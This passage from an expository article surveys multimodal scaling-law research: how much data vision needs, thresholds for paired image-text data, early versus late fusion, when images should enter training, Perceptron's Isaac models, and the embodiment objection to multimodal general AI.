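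Studies also disagree about how much data vision needs. In the dense models of Tong and colleagues, the best number of training tokens grows with compute to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. Because this difference compounds, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much visual data per token of text as one with 1 billion, and a model with 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. With a mixture of experts, the exponents are closer, at 0.59 and 0.64. Khandelwal and colleagues get 0.50 for both text and images, so in their models the data needs of vision and language grow at the same rate. The exponent evidently depends on how a model represents images, and planning a large training run around either figure would be unwise. If vision does need far more data, repeating the same images will not solve the problem, because by their estimate endless repetition helps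 only as much as one extra pass over fresh images.

### Does the barrier exist?

For balanced mixtures with weak interactions, the 2026 law reduces to an average of single-modality losses plus a term for model size and a term for data. This is almost the same form as the 2023 law, but without the constant $C$. Khandelwal and colleagues left $C$ out because, with unlimited text and an unlimited model, the remaining loss on text is just the unpredictability of text, which no number of pictures can reduce. A constant makes sense only when the modalities come in pairs and the loss covers both, since a picture makes its own caption easier to predict.

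The objection is sound, and it applies to speech and text, the only pair the 2023 study tested. The speech came from unlabelled recordings and the text from an unrelated corpus. A constant may still describe the gain well over the sizes studied, but it should eventually fail at larger sizes.

Without $C$, synergy depends on the signs of a modality's two coefficients. If both are negative, as they are for text trained with images, a larger model narrows the gap but never comes out ahead of one trained on the same text alone. For understanding images, where text adds to the value of the data but takes up capacity, a large enough model does come out ahead. Khandelwal and colleagues find no clear synergy between speech and text, but their largest model is less than half the size at which the 2023 team saw the crossing, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. They regard their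 coefficients as specific to their tokenizers, data and architecture.

### What only pairs can teach

None of these laws accounts for whether a photograph comes with its own caption or an unrelated sentence. In September, Ma and Narayanan (2026) isolated the effect of pairing in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* by keeping the amount of each modality fixed and varying only the share that came in matching pairs.

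Their clearest experiment gives the model pictures of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken ones, and asks for a four-digit answer. The first digit of the answer is only in the picture, the second is only in the recording, and the third is in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one number in the picture and one in the recording, so neither source is enough on its own. Training on unpaired examples improved the model's answers for the first three digits but not the fourth, no matter how many examples were used.

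The model did no better than chance on the fourth digit until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Ordinary scaling laws have no such threshold, because the loss they describe falls from the first data onward. A similar threshold appeared in a harder task, judging whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The typical run there needed about 2,550 pairs, and some runs never did better than chance.

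Pairs also made unpaired data more useful. In a test of answering questions about images, adding 124,000 questions without their images cut the loss by 0.92 nats when the model had 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats when it had about 4,000.

Ma and Narayanan turned this into a law with separate terms for information available from either modality, from only one, and only from both together. To compare it with the 2023 law, they added a pairing term to the older formula and fitted both to runs in which less than half the data was paired. On fully paired data, the older law's predictions of the loss were off by 10.4 percent on average, compared with 3.2 percent for the best of their sixteen variants. The gap nearly vanished when they predicted results for larger data sets (5.1 against 4.5 percent). The 2023 law thus handles scaling reasonably well but has no term of its own for pairing.

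In the speech and text experiment, the 2023 model had no matching pairs of recordings and transcripts, so any gain probably came from patterns that spoken and written language share. The result is not evidence that the model learned to combine information from speech and text.

It is unclear how much the threshold matters for systems like Chameleon. Ma and Narayanan used small classification tasks and models of at most 210 million parameters, and did not test generative pretraining. With 1.4 billion image-text pairs, Chameleon would pass a threshold of a few thousand almost immediately, unless each new way of combining words and pictures has its own threshold.

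## Does early fusion beat adapters, and does general AI need it?

None of the scaling laws above compares early fusion with late fusion, but Shukor's team at Apple did so in April 2025. They trained models of both designs from scratch, with roughly 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, on the same mixture of captioned images, web pages with pictures and plain text. The late-fusion models have an image encoder, while the early-fusion models pass patches of raw pixels through a single linear layer.

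The two designs performed almost equally well. With the best choice of model size and data for a given amount of compute $C$, the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.0492}$ for early fusion and $C^{-0.0494}$ for late fusion. Either way, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6 percent on five sets of questions about images, and the late-fusion model averaged 46.8 percent.

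The designs differ more in how model size should grow with compute. According to the fitted laws, if compute increases tenfold, an early-fusion model should be about 3.4 times larger and a late-fusion model about 4.3 times larger, so the late-fusion model takes more compute to run. This estimate is rough because the exponents behind it differ by 0.11, and refitting the law to random resamples of the runs shifted the exponent by about 0.09. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory for the same compute.

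So merging at the input costs nothing when everything starts from scratch, and it brings some modest savings.

### Starting from finished parts

Few developers train late-fusion models from scratch. Most reuse an already trained language model and encoder, and early fusion looks weaker compared with that approach.

Shukor's team tested this in two smaller experiments. The first compared two early-fusion models, one that started from a 1-billion-parameter language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and one that started from random weights. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up within 100 billion multimodal tokens. On plain text and illustrated web pages, it might need up to 1 trillion. The team concludes that training from scratch could be more efficient, because training the language model on its 2 trillion tokens also cost money. That reasoning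 is fair for a laboratory that has no language model yet, but not for one that can download the model for free.

They then started both designs from the finished language model and gave the late-fusion one a trained image encoder as well. With longer training, early fusion could match late fusion on text and web pages, but captions remained harder. Late fusion worked best when the encoder stayed frozen, reaching 54.1 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 43.5 percent when the encoder kept learning at the full rate. Further training should in principle help the encoder keep details it would otherwise discard, but it can evidently also lower accuracy.

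The head start from a trained encoder can persist as compute grows. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two series of mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.4 billion active parameters, one using SigLIP 2, a trained image encoder, and the other taking in raw image patches. On text, the two series were within about 2 percent of each other in compute efficiency. On multimodal data, the models without an encoder did worse at every budget, and even at the largest, a model with the encoder needed only 62 percent as much compute to reach the same loss.

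The gap was closing, though. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that the two curves will meet at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly enough to train a model with 2.4 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens. They estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a large 2026 model, took more than a thousand times as many. If the extrapolation holds, a frontier developer loses no performance by dropping the encoder. But the encoder stayed the same size while the language models grew, and with a bigger encoder the curves might meet later.

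The crossing point also depends on the task. Early-fusion models without an encoder had nearly caught up on science and mathematics problems and were gaining fast on charts. They had much further to go on captions, screenshots and reading text in images, the tasks that depend most on seeing.

The training curves suggest why. These models predict only text, so image patches receive a training signal only when text tokens attend to them. At first the patches contain nothing useful and get little attention, so they improve slowly. Then the loss drops sharply. In one model, the share of twelfth-layer attention going to image tokens rose from 0.22 before the drop to 0.65 after it. By then the early layers were acting as an encoder, so a model that starts with a trained encoder can skip this stage.

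Another way to reuse a language model is to freeze all its layers and train new weights for vision. *X-Fusion* (2025) describes a system that does this, and LMFusion (December 2024) takes a similar approach. Freezing the layers preserves the model's ability with text, but it also prevents training on images from improving that ability, and that improvement is a large part of the case for sharing parameters.

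### When should images enter training?

Some developers now use "early fusion" to mean introducing images early in training, whether or not the model has an encoder. This usage concerns joint training rather than where modalities merge, and the evidence on joint training is more favourable to Aghajanyan.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes a test in which the total amounts of text and image data stay fixed and only the schedule changes:

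| Images begin | Image share from then on | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

An early start was better on all of these measures, including those that involve no images.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found more of a trade-off. Their scaling law, published in November, has an extra term for the switch from text to mixed data:

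$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{K}{N^{\eta}} \pm \frac{B}{N^{\gamma}}\,\rho(R)\,\Phi$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of training tokens, with each token of the other kind counted as a fraction of a token. A caption token counts as 0.44 of a text token for learning text, but a text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption token for learning captions. In the last term, $\rho(R)$ rises from 0 to 1 with the share $R$ of image data after the switch, and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 as training on the new mixture continues. The term adds to the loss on text and subtracts from the loss on captions.

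If the amounts of text and images are fixed, changing their order affects only that last term. Delaying the images concentrates them at the end of training, which helps captions and hurts text. The fitted $\gamma$ is 0.5 for captions and nearly zero for text, so a model four times as large gets half the benefit on captions but is hurt nearly as much on text.

In their own test, going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters cut the late start's advantage on captions from 0.159 to 0.095 nats, close to what the law predicts. And the advantage did not carry over to benchmarks, where a late start brought no consistent gain in answering questions about images. (The latest schedule had no text at all after the switch, and it wrecked the model's language ability. Nobody would do this in practice. A milder schedule that kept 22 percent text raised the text loss of the larger model by 0.13.)

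*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also favours introducing images early in training, and its team tested their main findings on models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. They use the term "vision laziness" for the tendency of a model introduced to images late to rely too much on what it learned from language. Shown the refrigerator, such a model might list eggs because refrigerators usually contain them.

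The case for joint training is therefore reasonably good, but it does not strengthen the case for removing the encoder, because Moonshot and Liew's team both used a trained encoder throughout, as did the default model in the Physics study. Moonshot also did not strictly follow its own advice. It built Kimi K2.5 from an encoder, an adapter and Kimi K2, a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It then trained the combined model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images together, so by the table's measure Moonshot introduced images about halfway through training.

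Practice elsewhere is just as mixed. Chen and colleagues list Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling among recent models without an encoder. Liew and colleagues cite Inkling 2 Small, also from Thinking Machines Lab, as an example of a model with a trained encoder.

### What Perceptron builds

Aghajanyan's company, Perceptron, has not repeated Chameleon's approach. Its 2025 model, *Isaac-0.1*, uses late fusion, joining the language model Qwen3-1.7B to a SigLIP 2 encoder, and has 2 billion parameters in total.

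Isaac 0.5, the robot model of August 2026, is closer to his earlier position because it uses a single shared sequence. Perceptron describes the model's 36-billion-parameter network as "Qwen-family", which could mean that it started from Qwen's trained weights or only that it copies Qwen's architecture. The company also says it trained video understanding and robot control together "from the beginning", but this may refer only to the beginning of Perceptron's own training. The model was trained on 3 trillion multimodal tokens, less than a third of Chameleon's total, so it seems more likely that it started from Qwen's weights.

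Cost is probably the main reason for this. A small company has little to gain from training on a trillion tokens to match a language model it can get for free. But cost does not explain everything. Isaac 0.5 can output robot movements as discrete tokens, from a vocabulary of 2,048, but for smooth control it uses a separate diffusion component that outputs continuous values. Here, at least, Perceptron has moved away from Chameleon's principle that everything should be a token.

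The most interesting result from Isaac 0.5 concerns how much one kind of data can replace another. Training a robot usually requires teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records the movements. Perceptron trained models on different mixtures of teleoperation and ordinary video and measured how well they predicted the actions in recordings held out from training. To reach the same loss:

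- with 1,000 hours of general video, a model needs about 5,900 hours of teleoperation
- with 1 million hours of general video, it needs about 28 hours

That is 210 times less teleoperation for 1,000 times more video, or about 170 extra hours of video for each hour of teleoperation replaced. The trade is worthwhile if video is at least about 170 times cheaper per hour, as it surely is when the video already exists.

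This is the best evidence from Aghajanyan's recent work that one modality can substitute for another. But the figures come from a curve fitted to loss, and a lower loss in predicting actions does not guarantee that a robot will complete a task. The benefit also may not come from the shared sequence, since a late-fusion model might gain from a million hours of video too.

### Do images make a model more general?

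One network that handles many modalities is not automatically a step towards general AI. DeepMind's Gato (2022) played video games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm with a single set of weights. If such a system does most of its tasks worse than specialised models, and does nothing new, then several specialised models that call one another as tools would be more useful. The case for a single network therefore depends on synergy between modalities. The 2023 law predicts that synergy will come with scale, but its only large test involved speech and text.

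More recently, researchers have looked for synergy in abilities instead of average loss. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained encoder-free models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without 75 billion tokens of image data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same. On puzzles about mazes and maps written entirely in text, the models trained with images did better, and their lead grew with model size up to 3 billion active parameters. The study had no late-fusion models for comparison, so it cannot show which design is better.

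Wu and colleagues' fitted curves also imply that training on images helps with text in general. With the most image data, a model needs about 10 percent less compute on text to reach a given text loss, though 17 percent more compute in total. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training on images makes models worse at text, but their models, unlike Wu's, predict images as discrete tokens.

Moonshot saw a similar effect in a much larger model. It trained Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems that require looking at an image. Afterwards, the model's score on a text-only test of graduate-level science rose from 84.3 to 86.4 percent. Moonshot went further in its announcement, claiming that the trade-off between vision and text disappears at scale. That seems premature, because the same amount of extra training on text problems might have helped just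 as much.

However, the Physics study found that adding image-understanding data slightly lowered language scores, which its team attributes largely to the unusual style of captions. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved every kind of visual understanding they measured. Since text has so far helped vision more than the reverse, a developer who wants a general system would be right to put most of the effort into text and add images for what they teach about space.

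### The objection from embodiment

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate at Brown University, rejects the whole approach in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He argues that combining modalities will not produce a general intelligence, which must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot.

Spiegel doubts that predicting text gives a language model an understanding of the physical world. People can play the board game Othello with pen and paper because it consists of symbols, but they can't sweep a floor that way. A model may reject "the fridge is in the apple" because it has learned a very large number of rules about which words go together, without any grasp of size. He cites an analysis that found a network trained on Othello moves had learned rules of thumb that fit its training games but fail in other legal games.

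He thinks adding modalities does not help, for three reasons. First, separate encoders and decoders, each with its own training objective, scatter the meaning of a concept and may make it inconsistent. Second, the division into text, images and actions is arbitrary, since people use the same eyes to read and to look at things. Third, a model trained on the products of human thought learns existing concepts but not how to form new ones.

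Much of this supports early fusion. Spiegel mainly criticizes systems made of separately trained modules, and one of his remedies is a unified representation with no serious architectural distinction between images and text. Chameleon's shared network comes fairly close to that, and a model that processes text as pixels would come closer.

His point about symbols is weaker than it looks. Words cannot fully describe how to sweep a floor, but a token can also stand for a patch of an image or a small movement of a robot's arm, and with enough bits the loss of detail becomes negligible. Isaac 0.5 also weakens his claim that developers lack the embodied data to scale up, if ordinary video can replace most of the teleoperation.

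Two of his objections still hold. Rules of thumb can lower the loss on video just as they can on text, so merging modalities does not force a model to learn how the world works. Recorded video also doesn't show what would have happened if, say, a robot had pushed harder. A model may have to act and observe the result to learn that, however it fuses its inputs. How much this matters depends on whether "general" AI must handle physical tasks such as untying knots, or only most intellectual ones.

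Evidence from the strongest current models cannot settle the issue. Much of their best work is in mathematics and software, where the problem and the answer are both text. This doesn't show that text is enough, because the models also accept images, and the leading American companies do not disclose in detail how they train them. Wu's maze puzzles show that a skill that appears only in text can come partly from pictures. But images may also have contributed nothing to a multimodal model's ability to prove a theorem. Isolating their effect would require comparing two frontier-scale models that differ only in whether, and how, images entered their training.
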